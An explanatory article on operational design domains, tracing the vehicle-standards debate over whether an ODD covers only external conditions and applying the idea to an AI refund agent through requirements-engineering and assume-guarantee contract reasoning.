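# Environment and configuration in defining an AI agent's operating domain

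## What are an operational design domain and an agent's configuration?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed an automated system. The term comes from automated driving. A car that steers and brakes for itself on a dry motorway may be dangerous on a snowy village street, so the manufacturer states which roads, weather, traffic and times of day the system can handle. Researchers have since applied the idea to software agents, which are language models that can act in other computer systems as well as answer questions. These agents don't drive through weather or traffic, so it is less obvious what their domain should contain. The people deploying an agent set which tools it has and what it may do with them, and these settings are its configuration. They are the easiest thing to write down, but they describe the agent, and a list of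 them can entirely leave out the customers, messages and computer systems it will encounter.

### The ODD of a vehicle

Most later documents take their definition from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers that people in the field usually call J3016. An ODD, in its wording, is the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". The definition then gives examples without closing the list: restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. (Standards disagree on whether the conditions are only those outside the vehicle.)

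One of SAE's examples is a feature that drives only on motorways with fully controlled access, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables it includes, and works as designed only when every variable is within its limits.

The ODD is separate from how much of the driving the system does, which SAE grades from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready as long as the system stays within its ODD, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. The level alone is a poor measure of how capable the technology is. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, because a fixed course behind physical barriers keeps out nearly everything that makes driving hard. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is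 much harder to build. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of a feature must include both its level and its ODD.

### What the ODD is for

An operational design domain is mainly used to limit a claim about safety. Under guidance from the University of York, a manufacturer that defines the operating conditions commits to the vehicle operating safely within them, detecting when they no longer hold, and then reaching a safe state. If the manufacturer cannot show enough safety within the conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further. This narrows the claim to what the evidence supports, and it is easier than building a better car.

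The ODD helps readers of the claim too. Khastgir (2020), in the British Standards Institution specification *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, calls the aim "informed safety", meaning that users know what the system can do and where its limits lie. The ODD is also an input to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted a framework for driverless systems that rests on safety cases, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers have to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed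 limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

Testing also starts from the ODD. A shuttle on a set urban route will meet pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system whose ODD is a dry, four-lane divided road will face different situations. ASAM, a standards association, calls the ODD fundamental to working out which situations matter. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard on the subject, sets out a procedure for this. Testers analyse the ODD to produce scenarios, add the desired behaviour of the vehicle and the behaviour of the traffic around it, and compare the resulting set with the ODD to see what they have missed. They also test at and beyond the ODD's boundary. For instance, a system should refuse to switch on if a driver tries to activate it outside its ODD.

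An ODD's boundary has to be precise. Under the ISO draft, a manufacturer that lists a broad condition commits its system to handling everything that condition includes. If a system can manage only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, its ODD needs to include that figure, because "rain" alone would also cover downpours.

### Leaving the ODD

An ODD records the conditions that engineers designed a system for, but a vehicle can meet others on the road. The ISO draft has two more terms for the real conditions a vehicle meets. The target operational domain is the conditions the system may meet where its owner deploys it, including those outside the ODD. The current operational domain is the conditions it is meeting now.

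Suppose a commuter buys a car with SAE's motorway feature and uses it on the same road all year. The ODD is slow traffic, fair weather, good markings and no construction. The target operational domain is every condition on that road over the year, including fog in November and resurfacing in the spring. At a given moment, the current operational domain might be a queue of cars, drizzle and a worn road marking on the left.

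ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition can cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain, and concludes that the vehicle needs a way to cope when it reaches the edge of its ODD. While driving, the system has to compare current conditions with the ODD in close to real time and predict when it will reach a boundary early enough to respond.

When an exit is imminent, both ISO and Khastgir allow three responses:

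- The system can ask a person to take over. SAE calls this a request to intervene, and it applies at Level 3. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, to give the person time.
- It can switch to a degraded mode, in which it carries on with reduced performance.
- It can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. That may mean stopping in the lane or, better, pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

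A Level 4 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without help. A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over, but that person may not respond. SAE, whose document imposes no requirements, says a Level 3 vehicle may have a back-up function that stops it in its lane. China's mandatory standard requires the system to perform the minimal risk manoeuvre itself if the person fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The standard appeared in July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

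A brief lapse in the required conditions does not always count as leaving the operational design domain. SAE describes a Level 3 feature that needs clearly visible lane lines and comes to a short stretch where they have faded. The feature relies on its map and the car ahead until the lines return. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system issues a request to intervene. A failed radar sensor can trigger the same request on a clear day, even though nothing outside the car has changed.

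### The parts of an agent

Like a vehicle, a software agent consists of parts that somebody chose and put together. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three: a model, which makes the decisions; tools, functions the agent can call to fetch information or take action; and instructions, which set out how the agent should behave. Software runs the model in a loop until it reaches a stopping point.

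*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a single turn of the loop. The model receives the agent's whole context, which consists of the developer's instructions with the list of tools, the user's request, and every earlier tool call with its result. The model then outputs either a final answer or another tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, so whatever the tool returns becomes part of the model's next input.

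The software that does all this is the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the scaffolding around a model, made up of the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. The harness often enforces permissions, which are rules that allow an action, block it, or hold it until a person approves. OpenAI's guide recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and the money at stake. The harness can then pause before a risky call.

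The agent's configuration is everything its deployer sets: the model, the instructions, the tools, the permissions, any spending limit, and the rules on approval. Someone with access to the settings can read all of it and change it in an afternoon.

### What an agent acts on

An agent's tools connect it to the world in which it works. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes this "task world" from the harness. Three parts of the task world matter here. A target system is a system whose state the agent reads or changes, such as a payment service or a code repository. A counterparty is a person, organisation or other agent that the agent deals with. A content source is anything that supplies text, files or data that end up in the agent's context.

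*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) offers a small formal model that distinguishes a target system from the tool that reaches it, since the two are easy to confuse. The model represents the system as a set of states and a set of operations, where $P(s' \mid s, u)$ is the probability that operation $u$ moves the system from state $s$ to state $s'$. In a payment service, $s$ might be "order paid" and $u$ a refund. The new state $s'$ is then usually "order refunded", but sometimes it is still "order paid" because the bank declined the request.

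The agent sees an observation, $z_t = \Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}(h_t)$, which is what the interface $\mathcal{I}$ discloses of the history $h_t$ up to that step. This observation may not reveal $s'$. For example, one interface to a payment service might return only the word "accepted", while another interface to the same service reports whether the money has arrived, so the agent knows more when it uses the second. Operations also differ in whether their effects can be undone. Some only read, some are reversible, some can only be compensated for afterwards, and some can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

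Content sources pose a different difficulty because the deployer rarely writes the content. An email tool returns whatever is in the inbox. Kim and colleagues point out that this includes messages from attackers, which an agent cannot avoid processing if its job is to handle email. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) makes a related distinction within an agent's surroundings, between the material that informs its reasoning and the systems whose state its calls change.

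Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. It notes that the same agent can access different data, and that the stakes are different, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on someone's phone.

### Two descriptions of a refund agent

For example, an online shop might deploy an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails to the support address, looks up their orders, and issues refunds of up to $100 without approval. A member of staff must approve larger refunds. The shop's manager wants to write down where the agent may work.

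The manager could describe the agent's configuration. The agent runs on a particular model and has instructions to follow the shop's returns policy. It has three tools, for reading the support inbox, looking up orders and issuing refunds. It is not allowed to change a delivery address or delete an order, and needs approval for any refund over $100.

Or the manager could describe its environment. The customers are private buyers in one country, who write in English, mostly about orders from the past two months. About 200 messages arrive on an ordinary day and three times as many in early January. Some contain forwarded notes from couriers, or photographs and receipts that somebody else produced. A few come from people who want refunds for goods that arrived in perfect condition. The payment service usually confirms a refund within seconds, but it occasionally times out after sending the money,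 and it cannot reverse a refund.

Both descriptions are accurate, and they hardly overlap. The one of the configuration would be just as true on a test server with no customers at all. The one of the environment would be just as true if a clerk answered the email. (Not every feature of the deployment sorts itself so neatly.)

Papers about agents differ on whether to start from the agent's configuration or its environment. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) characterises a domain-specific agent by its fixed range of tasks and the tools for them. Its example, which is similar to the shop's, is an airline support agent with access only to reservation tools, such as ticket lookup and refund. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which borrows the term ODD, starts from the environment. It defines the domain as a certified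 subset of the possible states of the world, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ODD}} \subseteq \mathcal{W}$, but lists authorisation rules among the dimensions of that subset, along with obstacles, visibility and time of day.

If the manager can give only one page to the person judging whether the agent is safe to run, a page on the agent's tools and permissions is easier to write and check than one on its environment. Does that page describe the agent's operational design domain, or only the agent?

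## Does a vehicle's domain describe only the world outside the vehicle?

Vehicle engineers still disagree about a question much like the shop manager's. They all agree that roads, weather and traffic belong in an operational design domain, but not on whether facts about the car itself do, especially the highest speed at which it may drive. SAE's definition doesn't settle this, because "operating conditions" could mean the conditions around a vehicle or everything on which safe driving depends, including the car's own speed and whether its driver is awake. Governments and standards bodies have read the phrase both ways, sometimes within a single document.

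### What the standards list

Two documents set out headings for describing an ODD. Khastgir's specification, which people in the field call PAS 1883, came into effect in August 2020. ISO published its international standard, ISO 34503, in August 2023, with the same three main groups of attributes. In Khastgir's version they are:

- Scenery, which is everything that stays in one place. It includes school zones and other special areas, the road with its lanes, slope and surface, junctions, bridges, tunnels, buildings and roadworks.
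- Environmental conditions, which are weather, particles in the air such as fog or volcanic ash, light, and connectivity. Connectivity is the vehicle's ability to exchange data with other vehicles and with roadside equipment, and to receive positioning signals.
- Dynamic elements, which are the things that move. These are the traffic and the "subject vehicle", meaning the automated vehicle itself.

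Almost all of this is outside the car, and Khastgir wants it described in detail. A manufacturer has to give the average wind speed in metres per second and a separate figure for gusts. Night means less than 1 lux of ambient light. Traffic includes parked cars and animals. ISO adds that scenery can change while staying in place, as traffic lights and movable bridges do.

Khastgir defines dynamic elements as all movable objects and actors, so they include the automated car itself, called the subject vehicle. Its speed is a compulsory attribute of the ODD. A manufacturer may also add the fixed routes the car follows and the manoeuvres it can perform, such as changing lanes or turning left. Khastgir suggests that a list of manoeuvres would help describe a degraded mode, which the car might enter because of bad weather or a fault in its own systems. An ODD with such a list can therefore include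 what the car can still do after one of its own systems fails.

Khastgir excludes the human driver and the dispatcher, who sends out automated vehicles, from the ODD definition, although both should respect the ODD's limits. ISO's 2022 draft likewise includes the subject vehicle but excludes the role of the driver or dispatcher. The definition therefore doesn't simply separate what is inside the car from what is outside it, since it includes the car's speed but excludes a driver sitting in the car.

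PAS 1883 is inconsistent about whether the ODD describes only the world outside the vehicle. In the introduction, Khastgir describes the ODD as the "operating environment" in which a system can drive safely, which suggests that it does. A later clause requires the system to "monitor itself and the ODD attributes", as though these were separate. The two worked examples also describe only conditions outside the car. One, from the Capri project's off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, allows shared spaces, wind of up to 15 metres per second, rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and light or moderate snow, among pedestrians, animals and other non-motorised traffic. Neither example gives a speed for the vehicle, even though the standard requires one.

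ISO replaced "operating environment" with "operating conditions", but a similar tension remains in its texts. The 2022 draft requires the system to compare "the external conditions" with its ODD while it drives. The published standard defines the current operational domain as the conditions in the "immediate vicinity" of the system. A car that compared only external conditions with its ODD would not detect that it was driving over the speed limit.

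Some external attributes depend on how engineers built the vehicle. PAS 1883 requires connectivity to be listed only if the system needs it to drive safely. A shuttle that relies on satellites to find its position would have to list satellite reception, while a car that needs only cameras and a stored map could leave it out on the same street. Fog is another example. People usually describe it by visibility, but Khastgir points out that visibility measures human perception and applies directly only to sensors that work at the wavelengths people see. For other sensors, how much the fog obscures depends on the sensor's wavelength and on the size and composition of the droplets.

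An ODD is a fact about a product. ISO's published standard contrasts it with the target operational domain. The ODD "expresses a specification of the ADS", or automated driving system, whereas the target operational domain describes an environment in which many different systems may have to work. Similarly, a refrigerator's label might give the range of room temperatures in which it works properly. That range is a fact about the refrigerator, even though it refers to the kitchen's temperature, and another model in the same kitchen could have a different range. AVSC, an industry consortium, calls the ODD "part and parcel of a product's overall design" and argues that an outsider cannot discover all of it by testing the vehicle. An ODD can be a fact about the product even if all its conditions lie outside the car, so this does not settle the dispute over whether they all have to.

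### A speed limit that depends on the rain

An example that appears in both PAS 1883 and the 2022 ISO draft illustrates the difficulty. In Khastgir's version, a system may drive at up to 70 miles per hour when it is dry and up to 40 when it rains. The ISO draft uses the same numbers in kilometres per hour. Both versions are conditional limits, rules that tie a value somebody sets for the vehicle to a value of the environment. Here, a speed that the manufacturer can lower depends on rain, which it can't control.

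There are two ways to write such a limit down. Let $v$ be the car's speed in kilometres per hour and $r$ the rainfall in millimetres per hour. If the ODD includes the speed of the vehicle, it is a set of pairs:

$$\text{ODD}_1 = \{(v, r) : r = 0,\ v \le 70\} \cup \{(v, r) : r > 0,\ v \le 40\}$$

If the ODD contains only external conditions, it is just a range of rainfall. The speed then goes into a separate rule about how the car must drive within that range:

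$$\text{ODD}_2 = \{r : r \ge 0\}, \qquad v \le v_{\max}(r) = \begin{cases} 70 & \text{if } r = 0 \\ 40 & \text{if } r > 0 \end{cases}$$

Both versions allow exactly the same driving, but they classify violations differently. Suppose the car is going 60 when it starts to rain. Under $\text{ODD}_1$, it has left its domain but can return by slowing to 40. Under $\text{ODD}_2$, it is still inside its domain but is driving too fast. A regulator who asked how often a manufacturer's cars had left their ODDs could therefore get different answers about the same trips.

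The draft's wording fits $\text{ODD}_1$. It requires the dispatcher or the system to reduce the maximum speed in rain "in order to ensure operation within ODD boundaries", which makes sense only if those boundaries depend partly on speed. PAS 1883 is looser, since the dispatcher or the system "may decide" to reduce it.

Some links between attributes involve only conditions outside the vehicle. Khastgir gives the example of a system that may use motorways only when there is no rain. A manufacturer can tick "yes" for both motorways and rain on a checklist, but a simple table may have no place to record that the combination is excluded. A written definition can add this exception. It can also set time limits, as in the ISO draft's example of an ODD that allows heavy rain for up to two minutes.

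### China's footnote

Governments took up the question in FRAV, a United Nations working group on requirements for automated vehicles. FRAV worked under WP.29, the UN forum that adopted the 2026 rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, FRAV's members had agreed by September 2020 that manufacturers define ODDs, that regulators can restrict them, and that each feature of a driving system has its own ODD. They still disagreed about what an ODD could contain.

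China later proposed a footnote to the definition under discussion, which was nearly the same as SAE's. The footnote would say that "the ODD only refers to the vehicle's external environment condition", and that a different term could cover all the conditions together. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, an entry on a website that collects definitions from legal texts, briefly records the discussion. The record has no date, but China's proposal carries a number from the group's 39th meeting, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2023) dates a paper from the 42nd meeting to July 2023.

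The United Kingdom objected that this was not true of existing ODDs, because they included a maximum allowable speed, which is an internal constraint. The Netherlands agreed, adding that the ODD of an automated lane-keeping system restricts what the vehicle does by limiting it to driving in a single lane.

SAE sided with China. Its representative explained that the drafters had left the word "external" out of the SAE and ISO definitions because they thought it unnecessary. SAE thought the objectors were confusing an ODD with a capability. In its view, a system's maximum speed of 60 kilometres per hour is an internal limit, whereas being able to operate on roads with speed limits of up to 120 is a condition in its ODD.

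Both statements can be true of the same car. A system limited to 60 km/h may be safe on a 120 km/h motorway when traffic is slow, but dangerous there once traffic speeds up. Its manufacturer can therefore record the 60 km/h limit as a fact about the car and list slow traffic as a condition in the ODD. SAE's remark that "capability aligns with conditions" seems to mean that engineers can translate a car's internal limits into conditions on the road in this way.

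The translation is harder with the Dutch example. A system that cannot change lanes needs a road on which it never has to, and few roads are sure to meet that condition. The manufacturer could exclude lane closures, broken-down lorries and every other obstacle that would force a lane change, but the list would be long and would not mention that the system cannot change lanes. The rain example can be translated by excluding all fast roads in wet weather, but that would also rule out journeys that the car could have made safely by slowing down.

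The UK had good support for what it said about the existing texts. PAS 1883 makes the vehicle's speed compulsory, and older definitions mention speed too. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French government, quotes a 2016 definition from the US Department of Transportation and another from the UN regulation on lane-keeping systems. Both include "speed range" among the conditions in an ODD. But "speed range" could refer to the speed of the car, the speed of the traffic around it or the speed limit, which is the ambiguity SAE wanted to clear up. SAE's own definition does not include speed among its examples.

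The meeting did not resolve the matter. France preferred the definition without the footnote, which it thought might create ambiguity, and the chair at first suggested leaving the text alone. China then said an update to the standards included a footnote on the ODD, while the UK said the new update included maximum speed. The group eventually accepted China's footnote in square brackets, which in UN drafts usually mark wording that still needs agreement.

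### China's wider term

By March 2020, China had already proposed a different term, "operational design conditions", according to the WP.29 session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2020). China was concerned that the ODD did not take account of the driver's state.

An ODD that follows PAS 1883 leaves out the driver. This is a gap for a Level 3 system, which depends on a person who can take over. If the driver has fallen asleep, the feature is not safe to use, even on a dry, well-marked road with slow traffic. Adding the driver to the ODD would be one remedy, but it would make the term "ODD" even less clear.

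China's national taxonomy of driving automation, GB/T 40429-2021, instead uses two terms. The ODD covers only external conditions. The wider operational design condition (ODC) contains the ODD, the state of the vehicle, the state of its occupants and any other necessary conditions. A 2025 national standard lists the elements of the ODC. Fog, a failed radar or a sleeping driver could each make a motorway feature unsafe, but only fog would take the car outside its ODD. The failed radar would belong to the state of the vehicle, and the sleeping driver to the state of the occupants.

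Under this arrangement, the 60 kilometre limit belongs to the ODC but not the ODD. In the UN debate, SAE had separated that limit from the ODD but gave no common name to the two. The Chinese term, ODC, provides one, so a manufacturer can keep the ODD external without leaving out the internal conditions. A conditional limit, such as a maximum speed in rain, still has to connect the two parts, because the rain is in the ODD and the car's speed is not.

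People who use the wider term sometimes treat the narrow meaning of ODD as settled internationally. *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System*, a paper that SAE distributes, credits SAE and ISO with defining the ODD as the "necessary external environment conditions" for a system to operate. SAE's representative interpreted the definition that way at the UN, but acknowledged that the definition doesn't state this.

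ISO 34503 accommodates both approaches, so delegates on either side of the UN debate could cite it. Its main text has a subclause on the subject vehicle among the dynamic elements, as in PAS 1883. It also has an informative annex on operational design conditions (ODC), which manufacturers do not have to follow. The annex's title presents vehicle internal aspects as an addition to the ODD, describing the ODC as "including vehicle internal aspects to the ODD". However, a note in the main text presents them as separate, referring readers to the same annex for factors that constrain the system "apart from the ODD".

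### The 2026 United Nations rules

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a matching global technical regulation, No. 26, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. There are two texts because countries belong to different agreements and certify vehicles in different ways. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

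The definition does not seem to have settled the argument. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, commented on the draft global regulation in February. It welcomed a definition of the ODD aligned with SAE's taxonomy and its ISO counterpart, neither of which uses the word "external". The group also doubted the benefit of requiring more detail than ISO 34503 provides. It argued that manufacturers already have a reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD gives them more to validate. But the ISO standard treats the vehicle in two different ways, and relying on the standard means adopting both.

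The conditions manufacturers have to describe are more clearly external. Every item in Sidley's summary of the draft global regulation is a feature of the place, the weather or the traffic, and the speeds it mentions are road speed limits. The list does not include the car's own top speed or the state of its driver.

Recent UN papers also separate a fault in the car from an exit from the ODD. For a meeting in October 2026, the UK prepared a paper on "mitigated risk conditions", a term whose definition it left open. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper lists collisions, faults, remote termination, ODD exits and a user's failure to take over as separate reasons for a vehicle to enter such a condition. The UK had earlier insisted that an ODD has internal elements, but under this list a broken sensor on a clear day would count as a fault, and the car would still be within its ODD.

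A guidance document for the two regulations explains their requirements and gives examples without adding obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It went to WP.29 for the session of 16 to 20 November 2026. Its passages on the ODD address whether a manufacturer that wants to operate in a new area needs a new ODD.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises an August proposal suggesting that a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) might not describe only the world outside the vehicle. If a new area falls within the bounds of the existing ODD, and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there, the ODD can stay as it is. But if the area has different traffic laws, or road users behave differently from those the system has shown it can handle, the manufacturer has to amend its safety case.

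The mention of behaviour came from WMG, the research group at the University of Warwick to which Khastgir belongs. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) pointed out that the draft sentence about traffic laws was wrong without this mention, because an ODD includes no definition of traffic behaviour. WMG also asked for the guidance to consider traffic density and the types of moving things in the new area. In a companion proposal, WMG noted that dependencies in an ODD can hold between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. For example, an ODD might allow motorways in drizzle but not in a downpour.

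WMG's correction also complicates the external reading. The ODD leaves out how people drive in a city, even though that is as external to a car as the rain is. ISO makes a similar division between an ODD, which gives the operating conditions, and a test scenario, which adds what the other road users do. An ODD can therefore record that there are cyclists on a street without recording whether they stop at red lights. If a manufacturer moves its shuttles to a city with the same kinds of road, weather and traffic, but where cyclists routinely ride through red lights, it may be able to keep the same ODD but will need to change its safety case.

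## Is it a mistake to describe a domain by listing configuration?

The vehicle standards differ on whether a car's own top speed belongs in its operational design domain, but all of them include roads and weather, so none defines the domain only by facts about the car. The shop manager's page would define the refund agent's domain only by facts about the agent: its model, three tools and $100 limit.

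A more general reason to doubt the page comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a program has to achieve. In the 1990s, the researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave argued that a description of a program cannot by itself show that the program will do what its buyers want.

### The world and the machine

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine, which is the computer with the software developers will write, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. Jackson's 1995 book calls the environment the "application domain", in a passage that Verhoeff (2003) reproduces in *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*. In this older usage, a domain is outside the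 software.

Someone who buys a lift wants the car to come when a passenger presses a button, and can say so without mentioning a computer. But the computer has direct contact with only a small part of the environment. It can switch the motor on or off, set its direction, and read a sensor at each floor. To stop the car level with a floor, engineers also need facts about the equipment. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If the car rose 12 inches instead, the same program would stop it 3.75 inches too high, and an inspector who read only the program would find nothing wrong.

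Jackson puts the reasoning in one line:

$$E, S \vdash R$$

The requirement $R$ states what people want to be true in the environment. The specification $S$ states how the machine should behave where it touches the environment. $E$ is a set of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $E$ and $S$ alone. For the lift, $E$ includes the extra 8 inches, $S$ includes the rule for switching off the motor, and $R$ is that the car stops at the floor.

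Zave and Jackson present the same scheme in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, also from 1997, but call the facts in $E$ domain knowledge. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from that paper, describes such statements as being about the environment "as it would be without or in spite of the machine". Zave summarizes the paper more bluntly, calling the environment "the only thing" that counts for requirements. Engineers can also use the scheme to tell when their work on requirements is complete, since something is still missing if $R$ does not yet follow from $E$ and $S$.

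*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying and everybody who has paid to be able to enter. The software receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when somebody enters, and it cannot make anyone pay. But visitors have to push the barrier to enter, and they cannot push it while it is locked. The software can therefore keep out people who haven't paid by locking the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

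The zoo's other requirement, that visitors who have paid can enter, is too strong for any software to guarantee, because a police cordon could stop them. Jackson and Zave weaken it to require only that the machine not prevent paying visitors from entering.

A list of permissions for the turnstile software would have two lines, one for locking the barrier and one for unlocking it. Both lines could be correct even if visitors were climbing over it.

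The manager's page has the same gap. According to Jackson, a specification comes down to rules that, whenever a condition holds, either require the machine to do something within a certain time or forbid it to do something. "No refund over $100 without approval" is a prohibition with a condition, so it belongs in $S$. The shop might require that it lose no more than $500 to fraud for every 1,000 messages. That requirement cannot follow from the refund rule without some fact about how many customers are dishonest, and the list of permissions contains no such fact.

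Jackson also distinguishes failures caused by programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from failures in which the software does what its specification requires but the engineers were wrong about the environment. If an agent paid hundreds of dishonest claims without exceeding its permissions, that would be a failure of the second kind, and a log of its permission checks would show no violations.

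In a given environment, there may be requirements that no machine can meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell passengers apart, so the customer would have to change the equipment. A shop might want its agent to refuse refunds for goods that arrived intact, but an emailed photograph may not show whether a vase broke in the post or in the customer's kitchen. The shop could ask customers to send the goods back first, which would change the evidence available to the agent in a way that no new permission would.

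### Contracts with blank assumptions

Car and aircraft manufacturers face a practical version of this problem because their suppliers build components without seeing the whole vehicle. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes how manufacturers and suppliers can write down what they expect of each other. In its most general form, such a contract is a pair of sets, one of correct implementations and one of legal environments. The most straightforward kind is the assume-guarantee contract $(A, G)$, where $A$ states the assumptions about the component's environment and $G$ states what the component will do if they hold.

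Designers always make assumptions about the rest of the system, but they often leave them unstated, so nobody can check them. Benveniste and colleagues report that manufacturers and suppliers repeatedly have to redo work because the description of the environment and conditions of use was incomplete. It might omit how often other parts fail, or what could interfere with the component through a shared resource. Stating assumptions also makes it clear who is responsible for what.

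*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies these contracts to software agents, with a refund agent as an example. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about how much the agent may refund. The guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If $B$ is the set of all sequences of tool calls the agent can produce, the agent satisfies the contract when

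$$B \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}$$

where $\overline{A}$ is the set of sequences in which the assumption fails. Every sequence must either keep the guarantee or be one in which the environment broke the assumption first. If the policy service wrongly reports a limit of $10,000 and the agent then refunds $9,000, the contract does not count this against the agent.

The manager's list of permissions can supply a guarantee for such a contract but no assumptions. Their absence has two possible interpretations.

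If the manager means to assume nothing, then $A$ contains every possible sequence, $\overline{A}$ is empty, and the condition reduces to $B \subseteq G$. The agent must then keep its guarantee whatever it meets. This is reasonable for some guarantees. If the harness blocks every unapproved refund over $100, the agent will never issue one, however its customers behave. But if the guarantee is that the shop loses no more than $500 per 1,000 messages, assuming nothing means making that promise for every possible group of customers, much as a car manufacturer does when it lists "rain" without a limit.

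More likely, the manager has assumptions but hasn't written them down. The $100 limit probably seemed sensible because the manager believed that most of the shop's customers are honest and most orders are small. If so, the person judging the agent needs to see those assumptions, because the safety of the limit depends on them.

Whether the blank is a mistake therefore depends on what the page is meant to establish. A list of permissions may be enough to support a claim about the agent's own actions if the harness enforces the list, but it cannot support a claim about what happens to the shop's money. Contracts over tool calls don't entirely solve this problem either. The supervision method in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* checks one session at a time. This suits an assumption about a policy service's answer, but not one about the share of customers who lie,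 which has to be measured across thousands of sessions.

### The domain as a set of environments

The argument has a simple formal version. Let $e$ stand for an environment and $c$ for a configuration, and suppose the people responsible for an agent have decided which pairs $(e, c)$ are acceptable. The domain of a configuration is then

$$D(c) = \{e : (e, c) \text{ is acceptable}\}$$

The domain depends on the configuration, but it contains only environments. Similarly, the set of people who can wear a particular pair of shoes depends on the size of the shoes, but the set contains only people.

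Some invented numbers show how this works for the refund agent. Out of every 1,000 messages, a share $p$ is fraudulent. The agent wrongly pays 5% of the fraudulent requests, and each of them is for the largest refund the agent can issue without approval, a cap of $k$ dollars. The expected loss in dollars per 1,000 messages is

$$1000 \times p \times 0.05 \times k = 50pk$$

If the shop tolerates a loss of up to $500, then $50pk$ may not exceed 500, so the share of fraud $p$ may not exceed $10/k$. If nothing else about the environment matters, the domain of an agent with cap $k$ is every environment in which $p$ is at most $10/k$.

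| Refund cap | Largest acceptable share of fraud | Expected loss per 1,000 messages if the share is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% | $40 |
| $50 | 20% | $200 |
| $100 | 10% | $400 |
| $200 | 5% | $800 |

Suppose 8% of the shop's messages are fraudulent. With a cap of $50, the agent is well inside its domain. If the manager raises the cap to $200, the agent is outside it, although the same customers are sending the same sort of email. A document that defined the domain as "up to 20% fraud" under the old cap would no longer be true.

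With a $10 cap, the agent would stay within the tolerated loss even if every request it received were fraudulent, so a permission alone is enough in this case. But staff would have to approve almost every refund.

The manager would also need fresh evidence after raising the cap, because the 5% figure might no longer hold. If the shop measured it when the cap was $50, it covers only small claims, because staff dealt with everything larger. People who try to steal $200 may prepare better receipts. If the agent paid 10% of their requests instead of 5%, the largest acceptable share of fraud at a $200 cap would be 2.5%. A higher cap might also attract more fraud, which would raise $p$. Jackson allows for such changes by requiring the facts in $E$ to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and he warns that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

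The same set of acceptable pairs can also be used in the other direction, by fixing the environment and asking which configurations are acceptable. With 8% fraud, the cap may be at most $125. A manager often wants to know this, since the manager can choose the cap but not the customers. Part of *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* works in this direction. A robot or software agent may act only if the estimated state of the world lies inside its ODD. If it does, that state also determines an "autonomy envelope", which covers the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how far it may go before a checkpoint. The tools are therefore part of the envelope, not the ODD. In the paper's example, a care robot may use a badly lit corridor as long as it keeps its speed below a limit.

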